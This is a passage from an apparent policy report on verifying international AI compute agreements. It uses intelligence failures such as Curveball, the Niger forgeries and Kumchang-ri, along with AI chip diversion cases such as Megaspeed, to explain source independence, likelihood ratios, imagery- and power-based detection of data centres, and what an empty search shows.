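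Germany's Federal Intelligence Service, the BND, handled Curveball while he was seeking asylum there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. The BND questioned him and passed its accounts of the interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that handled human sources. That service sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND would not let Americans question him, saying that he refused to speak to them and knew no English.

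Nobody on the American side checked who Curveball was. The Defense HUMINT Service considered itself a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts, who could judge whether his story was technically plausible but not whether he had been where he claimed. In December 2000 the analysts still attributed the claim to a single source and warned that they could not confirm it. By October 2002, largely because of Curveball's reporting, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons.

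A large number of weak reports can look like strong evidence even if they all come from one source. If an analyst gives each of 100 reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and multiplies them as if they were independent, the combined ratio is nearly 14,000. If one person is the source of all 100, the correct ratio is the one that person's claim would justify on its own.

The agencies did think they had other support, but little of it concerned the question at issue:

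| Supposed confirmation | What was wrong with it |
|---|---|
| A second asylum seeker gave one report in June 2001 | He withdrew it in October 2003 |
| A source connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, gave one report | The Defense HUMINT Service declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report |
| Imagery matched places Curveball described | It showed that he knew the places, not what happened there |
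| American contractors found that his design would work | A workable design need not exist |
| UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents about "mobile fermentation" | They showed an interest in the idea |
| Several allied services judged him credible | They were judging the same man |

One other person had supplied a single report. A CIA official who took part in the internal debate in December 2002 recalled that without Curveball there was this one human source and "not much more". Readers of the October estimate could not have known this, because it attributed the mobile units to "multiple sensitive sources".

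Several people had noticed problems by then. An American official on loan to the CIA met Curveball in May 2000 and found that he spoke excellent English and appeared to be hung over. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that imagery showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. Analysts suggested Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another service that received his reports told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said.

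The plainest warning came over lunch in the autumn of 2002. According to the CIA division chief responsible for relations with the BND, the BND's representative called Curveball "crazy", said he might be a fabricator, and added that the BND would deny this if asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that the agencies had other evidence. In December, his staff officer for the region that included Germany argued against relying on Curveball in a heated meeting with an analyst from the CIA's weapons centre. The analyst, who won the argument, answered that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source.

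The warnings weakened as they moved up the chain of command. A memorandum after the December meeting played down the doubts. The division chief said that he later warned the CIA's deputy director, and that he mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN on 5 February 2003. Both men denied it. Powell used Curveball's story and the known fabricator's, and nobody had told him about the doubts over either.

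Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had warned the Americans and that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them. The officials had an obvious interest in shifting the blame to Washington. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes government records, the BND did refuse to certify Curveball's information in early 2003, but it also allowed the Americans to use it publicly.

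The errors continued after the invasion. In spring 2003 soldiers found two trailers, which the CIA described as probable mobile weapons plants. When shown photographs of them, Curveball identified parts similar to those he had described. His account and the trailers now appeared to confirm each other. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to make hydrogen.

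Ordinary checks finally exposed him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a production site. When CIA officers questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agencies withdrew all his reports that May. The CIA thought he had probably lied to get permanent asylum.

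Forged documents caused a similar error over uranium. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers describing the deal. The IAEA told the Security Council in March 2003 that the papers were not authentic. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. The CIA eventually concluded that the earlier reports were based on the same forgeries, so the papers could not confirm them. Britain maintained that its own claim about Niger rested on other intelligence.

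### Whether people notice a shared source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people discount claims repeated from a single source. Volunteers read news articles on questions such as whether Japan's economy would improve. In one version, several articles agreed and each cited a different primary source. In another, the same number agreed but all cited the same source. Across four experiments, readers were about equally confident in both cases, even when they had just said that agreement among separate sources was more believable.

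Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, suspected that readers were unsure whether different primary sources were independent, since several experts may use the same data. When the researchers made the independence clear, and compared each version with one that had no consensus, readers gave more weight to separate sources than to a single repeated one. Readers can therefore use the distinction, but they may need someone to point it out.

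Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers each produced an independent, imprecise signal about it. Some participants saw all four signals. Others saw the first computer's signal and three averages, each combining that signal with one of the others. This second group could recover the four original signals with simple algebra, but anyone who averaged the four numbers they saw would give the first computer's signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

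Many participants did roughly that, others worked out the right answer, and relatively few fell in between. Most had the mathematical skill to solve the problem, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates considerably. The error was also much less of a problem in simpler versions of the task.

None of these experiments tested weapons inspectors, who have more time and are more suspicious. But the researchers told the participants where the information came from, an advantage inspectors usually lack. A verification body should begin an assessment with a diagram showing which reports share an origin, before the list of reports.

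### The Megaspeed chips

The same problem arises with AI chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. American rules permitted such rentals at the time, according to Thairath Online.

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia sells for AI), worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That leaves about 50,000 uncatalogued, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the uncatalogued chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be Blackwells.

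| Possible explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Innocent: the chips arrived after Nvidia's count, or were in storage | Delivery dates and a second count |
| Innocent: they were in rented data centres that Nvidia did not visit | Leases, power bills and a visit |
| Innocent: Megaspeed lawfully sold or returned them | Sales and repair records, confirmed by the recipient |
| Innocent: customs data counted some chips twice, or converted servers into chips wrongly | Original customs entries and serial numbers |
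| Guilty: someone shipped them to China | Export records, or the chips themselves |
| Guilty: Megaspeed sold them to a front company that passed them on | The buyer's owners, premises and stock |

Some explanations that are innocent now would not be under a compute agreement. Chips in a rented hall would count as undeclared compute if nobody had declared them, even if they had never left Malaysia.

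Late deliveries probably don't explain the whole gap. Crypto News Navigator, summarising Bloomberg, reported that most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier and that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them. This summary is a weak source, and a verification body should get the original inventory.

Without such details, the gap is only modest evidence of diversion. Suppose 80% of companies that divert chips and 30% of honest companies growing this fast would show a gap this large (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is then about 2.7, which would raise the probability of diversion from 2% to 5%, or from 30% to 53%.

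Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The firm works for Megaspeed, so its conclusion would deserve limited trust. A list of serial numbers and locations would still be very useful because inspectors could check it.

Nvidia's position is less consistent. Chief executive Jensen Huang told the US Senate that the company had found no evidence that chips sent to Malaysia had gone elsewhere, but had blacklisted Megaspeed over suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). As in the DeepSeek case, Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding nothing. Huang also has a personal interest, having admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, according to *US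 blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The blacklisting took place in June 2025. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes later imports that Bloomberg found. Nvidia may still have kept its word, because it sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. But the imports show that Nvidia's list of its own sales can't serve as a complete list of a customer's chips.

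Governments have been investigating Megaspeed but have not publicly settled the matter. American and Singaporean officers inspected one of its sites in June 2025 and interviewed its former chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore's prime minister said in November 2026 that the authorities there had released her because they had no basis for prosecution, but were still investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry denied ever clearing Megaspeed, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (The Business Times, 2026). The ministry was checking with customs officers whether the company's local unit had sent chips abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

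On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that it and six other companies were "being or becoming involved" in diversion. A company can meet that standard without having diverted any chips. The department had been investigating since 2024 and may have secret evidence, but it was also under heavy pressure from Congress and the Treasury. A verification body that has already counted the press reports should not count the listing separately unless it learns what new evidence the listing was based on.

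A single piece of hardware may be more informative. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia GB300 chips in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte then said that it had shipped the server to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). The statement suits Gigabyte because it places any smuggling after the delivery. But the company was in a position to know, and its account points to at least one diversion through Malaysia. It doesn't show that Megaspeed was responsible. A full GB300 rack normally holds 72 chips, so the account also doesn't explain the other 50,000.

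### How many sources are there on Megaspeed?

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published on 9 October 2025, reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. Four days later, a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) urged the commerce secretary to act, citing "a recent report on Megaspeed". A Senate Banking Committee letter cited the Times article in June 2026, and in September the research group C4ADS (2026) cited Bloomberg and the Times in its description of the company. These three documents made the claim look better supported because they came from the Senate and a research group, but none added a new count of Megaspeed's imports.

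The two articles may not be independent on this point either. The Times got its records from ImportGenius, a trade-data company, and Bloomberg reportedly got its figures from another, Big Trade Data. Both companies may have drawn on the same Malaysian customs filings. If so, a clerk's mistake in those filings would appear in both articles.

The evidence comes from perhaps four original sources: customs filings, Nvidia's inventory, government inspections and the server in Shanghai. Even these overlap, since the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and some of what American officials believe may therefore come from Nvidia. The inventory is still valuable because Nvidia's staff looked at equipment on site instead of relying on import forms.

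Claims of independence in research papers need the same examination. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), states that six news outlets "independently reported" large-scale smuggling. The outlets described different transactions, including orders worth $103 million and $120 million, but reporters often found their stories by talking to chip sellers, who work with several distributors and have reasons to exaggerate their stock. CNAS also counted 132 online listings, which together implied about 100,000 H100s. If five sellers advertise the same chips, this method counts them five times. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

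### What an indictment adds

US prosecutors have charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. According to Epoch AI, the servers went to an intermediary that the indictment names only as Company-1. Company-1 and Megaspeed appear to be different businesses with different suppliers, so this case is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted anything.

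An indictment is usually stronger evidence than a press report. Prosecutors can demand company records and read private messages, and they know that defence lawyers will attack their claims at trial. A grand jury must also find probable cause. Indictments also name particular people, dates and shipments that a verification body can check. Epoch AI accordingly assumes in its model that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, whereas its range for the Megaspeed chips starts at zero.

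But a grand jury doesn't hear the defence, and an indictment doesn't prove guilt or quantity. The $2.5 billion is the value of what went to Company-1. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but it gives a figure only for those shipped there in April and May 2025, worth $510 million. Even convictions might not settle the total, since prosecutors can prove a crime with a few well-documented shipments. Convictions also wouldn't show where the chips are today or who uses them.

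A guilty plea is stronger evidence, because the defendant admits facts against his own interest. Epoch AI cites a plea agreement in another case, Hao Global, to support its belief that 1,776 H100s reached China. Defendants sometimes accept a prosecutor's version of events in return for a lighter sentence, so a verification body should still look for shipping records.

Independent sources can also describe the same chips. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, and its report often mentioned Supermicro servers. Its reporters looked at the market inside China, while the prosecutors investigated the supply from outside, so the two accounts support each other's claim that smuggling occurred. But adding the indictment's $510 million to the newspaper's $1 billion could count up to $510 million of hardware twice.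 Epoch AI says it can't tell how much the two overlap.

### Tracing a report to its origin

For each report a verification body receives, it could do the following:

1. Split the report into separate claims. "Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips" and "Megaspeed sent chips to China" need different evidence.
2. Follow each claim back to whoever first saw, counted or recorded the thing. If the trail ends at an anonymous source, write "unknown" instead of assuming a new one.
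3. Group the reports by origin, and ask what could make two origins wrong together, such as a shared database, official or motive.
4. Judge one likelihood ratio for each group. Raise it only if someone who repeated the claim also checked it.
5. Link every later assessment to its origins, so that if one fails, staff can find and correct everything that relied on it.

The last step would have helped in 2002. The Defense HUMINT Service issued a notice that the exile group's source was a fabricator, but did not attach it to his original report. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the source, and two months later they were using his report again.

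Anonymous sources often make the second step impossible to complete. A journalist won't name an informant but may confirm that the informant is not the one another newspaper used, or that the informant saw the chips in person. If the journalist refuses, the body can try several values for the probability that the reports share a source, as in the table near the start of this section.

### Forged evidence made with AI

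Until recently, a fabricator needed skill to invent a detailed story and usually needed an intelligence service's help to forge convincing photographs. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI has removed much of this difficulty. Mulligan describes how an informant could give a language model his colleagues' names, his organisation's structure and his own past reports, then ask for plausible new intelligence. The informant could run the model on his own computer to avoid surveillance. Methods for detecting fake images are improving, but so are ways of defeating them. Mulligan reasons from what the tools can do and doesn't count actual cases, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

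Detail and technical accuracy were two of the main reasons analysts believed Curveball. Both are now easy to produce, which lowers their likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a convincing purchase order for undeclared chips reaches the verification body in half of the cases where the chips exist. If forgers produce one in only 1% of cases where the chips don't exist, the ratio is 50, and a base rate of 2% rises to about 51%. If AI raises the rate of forgeries to 10%, the ratio falls to 5 and the probability to 9%, even when the document received is genuine.

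AI can also make dependent reports look independent. One person can use it to write twenty tips in different styles, each with its own photographs. Two strangers who ask similar models for a story about a hidden data centre may get matching details, because the models were trained on the same public documents. A state could also send the body many false tips about itself to hide a true one. Mulligan describes a similar tactic, in which a government generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one to mislead eavesdroppers.

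He recommends relying more on sources whom officers have met and tested over time. For AI compute, the body can also get records from whoever keeps them, and should ask the customs office for the import entry instead of accepting a tipster's scan. A serial number can be genuine while the story around it is false, as with the broker's photograph earlier, so the strongest check is to send an inspector to read the number off the chip.

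## What the body infers for itself from imagery, power and materials

Satellite images and electricity data let a verification body gather evidence without relying on informants or on the parties. The agreement is about undeclared chips, though, and the body has to infer their presence from the roofs and fans in an image or the megawatts on a meter. That inference can be wrong even if the image is perfect.

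An observation is something another trained person could confirm from the same image, such as a row of cooling towers beside a windowless building. Calling the site an AI data centre is an inference from that observation, and calling it undeclared is a further inference that also depends on the text of the agreement and what was declared. A report that "imagery shows an undeclared AI data centre" wrongly presents both inferences as things an image can show.

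The table follows one invented case from the image to the accusation.

| Claim | Chance that it is true if the claims above it are true | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| The objects beside the building are cooling towers | 95% | 95% |
| The building is a data centre | 75% | 71% |
| Most of its computers use AI chips | 70% | 50% |
| The chips exceed the amount that the agreement covers | 80% | 40% |
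| A party had to declare them and did not | 60% | 24% |

Although each step is more likely than not to be correct, the conclusion is probably false because it depends on all of them. Even the first step can fail, as when Epoch AI's researchers mistook condensers for cooling towers in Wisconsin. The last step can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a site appearing in the declaration under another name. That step is harder still if the agreement assigns rented chips to the customer's state, because companies often keep their rental deals secret, as Epoch AI warns.

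### How the signs fade as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the outward signs of a data centre change with its size. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100e, a rounder figure than the 1.4 kilowatts used earlier.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers, or a large chiller plant | Factories and very large commercial buildings |
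| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | A few condensers beside a 12-metre container | Shops and small businesses of every kind |

A cooling tower is stronger evidence of a data centre when it stands beside a small building than beside a very large one. A computing hall for 10,000 H100e needs about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. If nearly every data centre with 10,000 H100e has towers, the likelihood ratio in favour of a data centre is about 33 for towers beside a building in the smaller group and 2.3 for towers beside one in the larger group. These figures exclude factories, which are the more serious alternative explanation.

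Koopmanschap and Barten say the chiller for a site of 1,000 H100e would be unremarkable on a small or mid-size building. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since by their own figures only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, though with several million commercial buildings, that is still well over 100,000 places to check. Searching overhead imagery for sites of 100 H100e is hopeless, because 43% of commercial buildings have similar air-conditioning units. The draft treaty's limit is even lower, at 16 H100e.

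Other signs can be ambiguous or hidden. A large warehouse can look like a data hall, though trucks and loading bays around its edges usually distinguish it. Any large electricity user may have a substation, and substations are not always visible. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they may be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and Epoch AI has found that Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables showing. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too.

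The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch but much better for following their construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. A body that becomes suspicious of a finished building should therefore look for images taken during its construction.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws much the same power day and night, which sets it apart from most commercial buildings but not from smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores, telephone exchanges or cryptocurrency mines, which also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. The largest reach 500 megawatts, so a mine's metered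 power use can look just like that of a large AI site.

Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to rule out because they are also large buildings full of computers that give off heat. Their owners can switch them off for an hour without disrupting service to customers, so they have less need for backup generators. A long row of generators therefore suggests a data centre. But operators have converted some mines to AI, so even a correct identification can become outdated.

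These size limits are in megawatts, but an agreement would probably set its limits in H100e. Ten megawatts supports about 12,000 H100e at the ratio Epoch AI gives for Stargate Abilene, but fewer than 5,000 at the ratio for Huawei's site at Horinger. As chips become more efficient, a building too small to attract attention will hold more computing power.

Once the body suspects a particular site, sensors on the ground can help. Compressors and fans make noise and vibrations, which seismic instruments can pick up even from underground. The sensors have to be close to the site, however, so the body can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. Network traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

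### Clymer's classifier and the problem of false leads

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that uses satellite images to identify data centres. They report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

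Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit. A program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The program missed every site below 10 megawatts, and the largest it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the sample can't have included any sites between those two sizes. Detection might begin to fail anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites the perfect score above 10 megawatts covers, and its reliability depends on that number. The 95% interval for the true detection rate would reach down to 69% with ten sites and 93% with fifty. They acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis and that a better-equipped search might find smaller sites.

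They also give no rate of false alarms, which matters even more when a body searches a whole region. Suppose that the body screens 10,000 buildings, five of which are hidden AI data centres, and that its method finds all five and has a specificity of 99%, meaning that it clears 99% of the innocent buildings. (These figures are assumptions, not Clymer's results.) The method will then flag about 100 of the 9,995 innocent buildings as well as the five data centres. Any one flagged building is therefore about 95% likely to be innocent, though a minister who hears that the method is "99% accurate" will probably assume that it is a hidden data centre.

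A second test, for steady power draw, helps little if most of the false leads also pass it. The method flagged these buildings because they look like data centres, and many will be factories or cryptocurrency mines that also run all night. If all five real sites and only ten of the 100 false leads pass, 15 leads remain and a third of them are right. If 80 of the false leads pass, only 6% of the remaining leads are right.

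Images and power records can catch different mistakes, but they are not independent in the sense defined in the previous section, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent. Most of the electricity a building uses turns into heat, so an innocent building with a large, steady power draw is also likely to have a large cooling plant.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on detection of secret data centres, partly because of difficulties like these. They also think a state breaking a ban on large training runs might spread the work over many smaller sites. Tracking is the better foundation for chips made after an agreement starts, but the body would still have to search for chips that are already unaccounted for.

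### Kumchang-ri

In a well-documented case involving North Korea, US intelligence analysts drew a wrong inference from correct observations. On 17 August 1998 The New York Times reported that spy satellites had photographed a huge work site near the Yongbyon nuclear centre, where thousands of workers were burrowing into a mountainside. Unnamed officials told the paper that analysts believed the North intended to build a reactor under the mountain, along with a reprocessing centre to extract plutonium from used fuel. The US Defense Department denied that the story was accurate, but the press largely ignored the denial, according to the Nautilus Institute.

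*Kumchangni*, a Federation of American Scientists page last updated in 2000, lists the signs that people cited. South Korean reports described an artificial lake surrounded by 3,000-volt wire, with a large military force guarding the area. The 400,000-cubic-metre excavation could accommodate a 200-megawatt reactor. In October 1998 Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition member of South Korea's parliament, claimed that elite engineers, electric wiring and a dam for storing water proved that the installations there and at nearby Taechon were nuclear. He predicted they would produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

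Almost any underground military site needs power and guards, and many need water. Quinones made this point in *North Korea's Underground Construction* before anyone had inspected the site. He had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea, and had learned on his visits how many different things the country puts underground. He suspected American intelligence officials of leaking the story to influence policy, and urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

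Negotiating an inspection of the Geumchang-ri site took months. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. Talks in Pyongyang failed in November 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea dropped its demand for cash in March 1999 and the United States agreed to a pilot project for growing potatoes. The United States also continued its food aid, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. According to NTI, 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, arrived after the inspection.

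A team of fourteen Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. According to the State Department's statement, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed it several times by routes they chose. They saw dams under construction and an electric substation above ground, much as the reports had described. The tunnels were almost all still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment in them.

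The lack of equipment was weak evidence by itself, because the tunnels would have been empty at that stage whatever North Korea planned to put in them. *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) reports the State Department spokesman's explanation that the work had not reached the point at which anyone would expect equipment.

The measurements were much more informative. From the size and layout of the tunnels, the US government concluded that the complex was unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor, especially one of the Yongbyon type, and poorly designed for reprocessing. The earlier figure of 400,000 cubic metres was a total volume, so it could not show whether any one chamber was big enough for a reactor.

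Americans who returned in May 2000 found the site unchanged, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Neither visit could rule out a later conversion, and the US government had concluded that the complex could support a nuclear plant if it were substantially modified. An inspector who finds an empty hall under an AI agreement should measure its power supply, cooling pipes and floor strength, because these limit what the owner can install later.

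### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. Such tubes can serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and the CIA concluded that this was probably their purpose. They can also form the bodies of small rockets, and Iraq had for years made an 81-millimetre rocket from tubes of the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness.

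Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes Iraq ordered were more likely meant for rockets than for centrifuges. The tube walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, about three times as thick as the rotor walls in the centrifuge design the CIA compared them with. Iraq could have machined them down, but a buyer who wanted rotors would more likely have ordered tubes closer to the right size. The CIA stressed the tight specifications and the secrecy of the purchase. But international restrictions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for either use, so secrecy was to be expected regardless.

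The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which studies foreign ground weapons, judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. This judgment seemed to confirm the CIA's view by casting doubt on the rival explanation, but it was wrong. The presidential commission that examined the Curveball case criticised the centre for the error, because its analysts should have known about Iraq's earlier rocket.

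In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most agencies treated the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was restarting its enrichment programme. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes. IAEA inspectors then investigated in Iraq, and in March 2003 the agency told the Security Council it had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets. American investigators reached much the same conclusion after the invasion.

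The CIA had good grounds to say that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but it also had to ask how well they fitted rocket bodies. Suppose a buyer who wants rotors would order exactly these measurements 5% of the time, and a buyer who wants rocket bodies would do so 90% of the time (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio for rotors over rocket bodies is then 1/18. An analyst who initially thought the two uses equally likely should then put the probability of rotors at about 5%. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique discussed later, requires analysts to make this comparison.

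None of this could show that Iraq had no nuclear programme, because Iraq could have had one and made rockets as well. The Department of Energy still believed, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its programme. An order of rocket tubes has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for that broader claim, so analysts should have left it out of the calculation.

Many of the things bought for AI data centres also have other uses. A secret AI site would need transformers, pumps for liquid cooling and fast optical cable, but so would a weather service's new supercomputer. The body should ask which details of an order would differ between the two, such as the number of connections per rack, before it draws a conclusion from the order.

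### Beijing Military City

The argument that a place may well hold something because it could has already appeared in discussions of AI. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a new military complex in south-west Beijing might conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank and presents this as personal opinion.

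He relies on Financial Times reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. He adds that its military purpose would explain heavy security, that it has room to expand, and that a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He also argues that training works best on one huge campus, because distance between sites causes delays. He says he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there in his own preliminary, non-specialist review.

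The alternative that matters is a command centre without a data centre, and it would have every one of these features. An army would still guard it and dig bunkers, and the lake would be in the same place. So the likelihood ratio for these features is close to 1.

Capacity does help to exclude sites that are too small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has one large hidden data centre, and that 500 of its 50,000 guarded or industrial sites could hold it (again, invented figures). The average chance that a site holds the data centre is 0.0002% across all 50,000 sites and 0.02% across the 500 suitable ones, a hundred times higher but still only one in 5,000. Knowing that a site is one of the 500 doesn't distinguish it from the other 499.

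Two of Webster's supporting points are also weaker than they look. He compares the complex with Meta's planned campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, which he puts at about 92 acres. That figure equals the 4 million square feet of floor space Meta announced, so he is comparing one site's land area with another's floor space. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Meta expected its campus to cover an area almost the size of Manhattan, far larger than the Beijing complex. Webster also notes that a single campus is more efficient, but a government that wanted secrecy might accept some delay to use smaller sites, as Scher and Thiergart expect.

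Webster rightly notes that China would try to conceal any evidence of a covert programme, so a lack of evidence shouldn't reassure anyone much. But it can't support the claim that a programme exists either. If it did, every well-guarded site would become more suspicious the less anyone found there.

Better evidence is possible. A site with 100,000 H100e of Huawei chips would need about 210 megawatts at the Horinger ratio, which is a lot for a command centre. New power lines of that capacity would be worth investigating, as would a patch of the lake that stayed free of ice in winter or a large delivery of chips that no known data centre had received. The picture of excavators at the site in Webster's article is not evidence, because ChatGPT generated it. He labels it clearly, but someone who saved it without the caption could later mistake it for real imagery.

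### Grading the body's own inferences

Intelligence officers routinely ask about an informant's motives and record, but they are less likely to ask the same about a colleague who interprets satellite images. He has motives too, because finding a hidden site would help his career and justify the cost of the satellites. He also knows his own reasoning well but may never have thought hard about other explanations, particularly if he first looked at the building because he suspected it.

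An analyst's doubts can disappear as the report passes to more senior staff. "Probably a data centre, judging by the cooling" becomes "a suspected AI site" in the summary and "the site" at the meeting. By then, somebody may have interpreted new evidence on the assumption that the label was correct, as the CIA did with Curveball's claims when it found trailers that resembled his description. If other departments also adopt the inference, the result is circular reporting.

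To prevent this, the body could record each inference as if it came from an outside source. The count of cooling towers, the identification of the building and the type of chip would be separate entries. Each would include its author, a letter grade for that author's record on that kind of question, a probability and a list of assumptions. Staff should also link each entry to those it relies on, as they would link outside reports to their origins, so that nobody counts the towers and the conclusion drawn from them as two separate pieces of evidence.

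The body can test an imagery team's accuracy without waiting for real violations. Inspectors will visit many declared data centres, and the body can mix images of these with images of cold stores, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines whose use it has confirmed. Analysts who don't know the answers can then try to pick out the data centres. Thirty look-alikes would be far too few for this test, because a team with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have a 74% chance of making no false alarms. With 300, that chance would fall to about 5%.

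## What it means to search and find nothing

A verification body that searches for undeclared compute will usually find nothing. An empty search is stronger evidence of compliance when the search was more likely to find any violation that existed. An inspector who walks through every room of a building and sees no servers has good reason to think there are none. An analyst who sees no hidden data centre in satellite images of a whole country has learned much less, because a small one would look like thousands of other buildings.

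### The arithmetic of an empty search

The detection probability, d, is the chance that a search would find a violation if there were one. If p is the base rate, then after a search that finds nothing

probability of a violation = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

After a search finds nothing, the probability of a violation is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)], where p is the probability before the search and d is the chance that the search would detect a violation if one existed. The numerator is the chance that a violation exists and the search misses it. The denominator adds the chance that there is no violation. Suppose p is 20%. If d is 80%, the result is 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. If d is 30%, it is 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. Both searches find nothing, but the first lowers the probability of a violation by about three quarters and the second by about a quarter.

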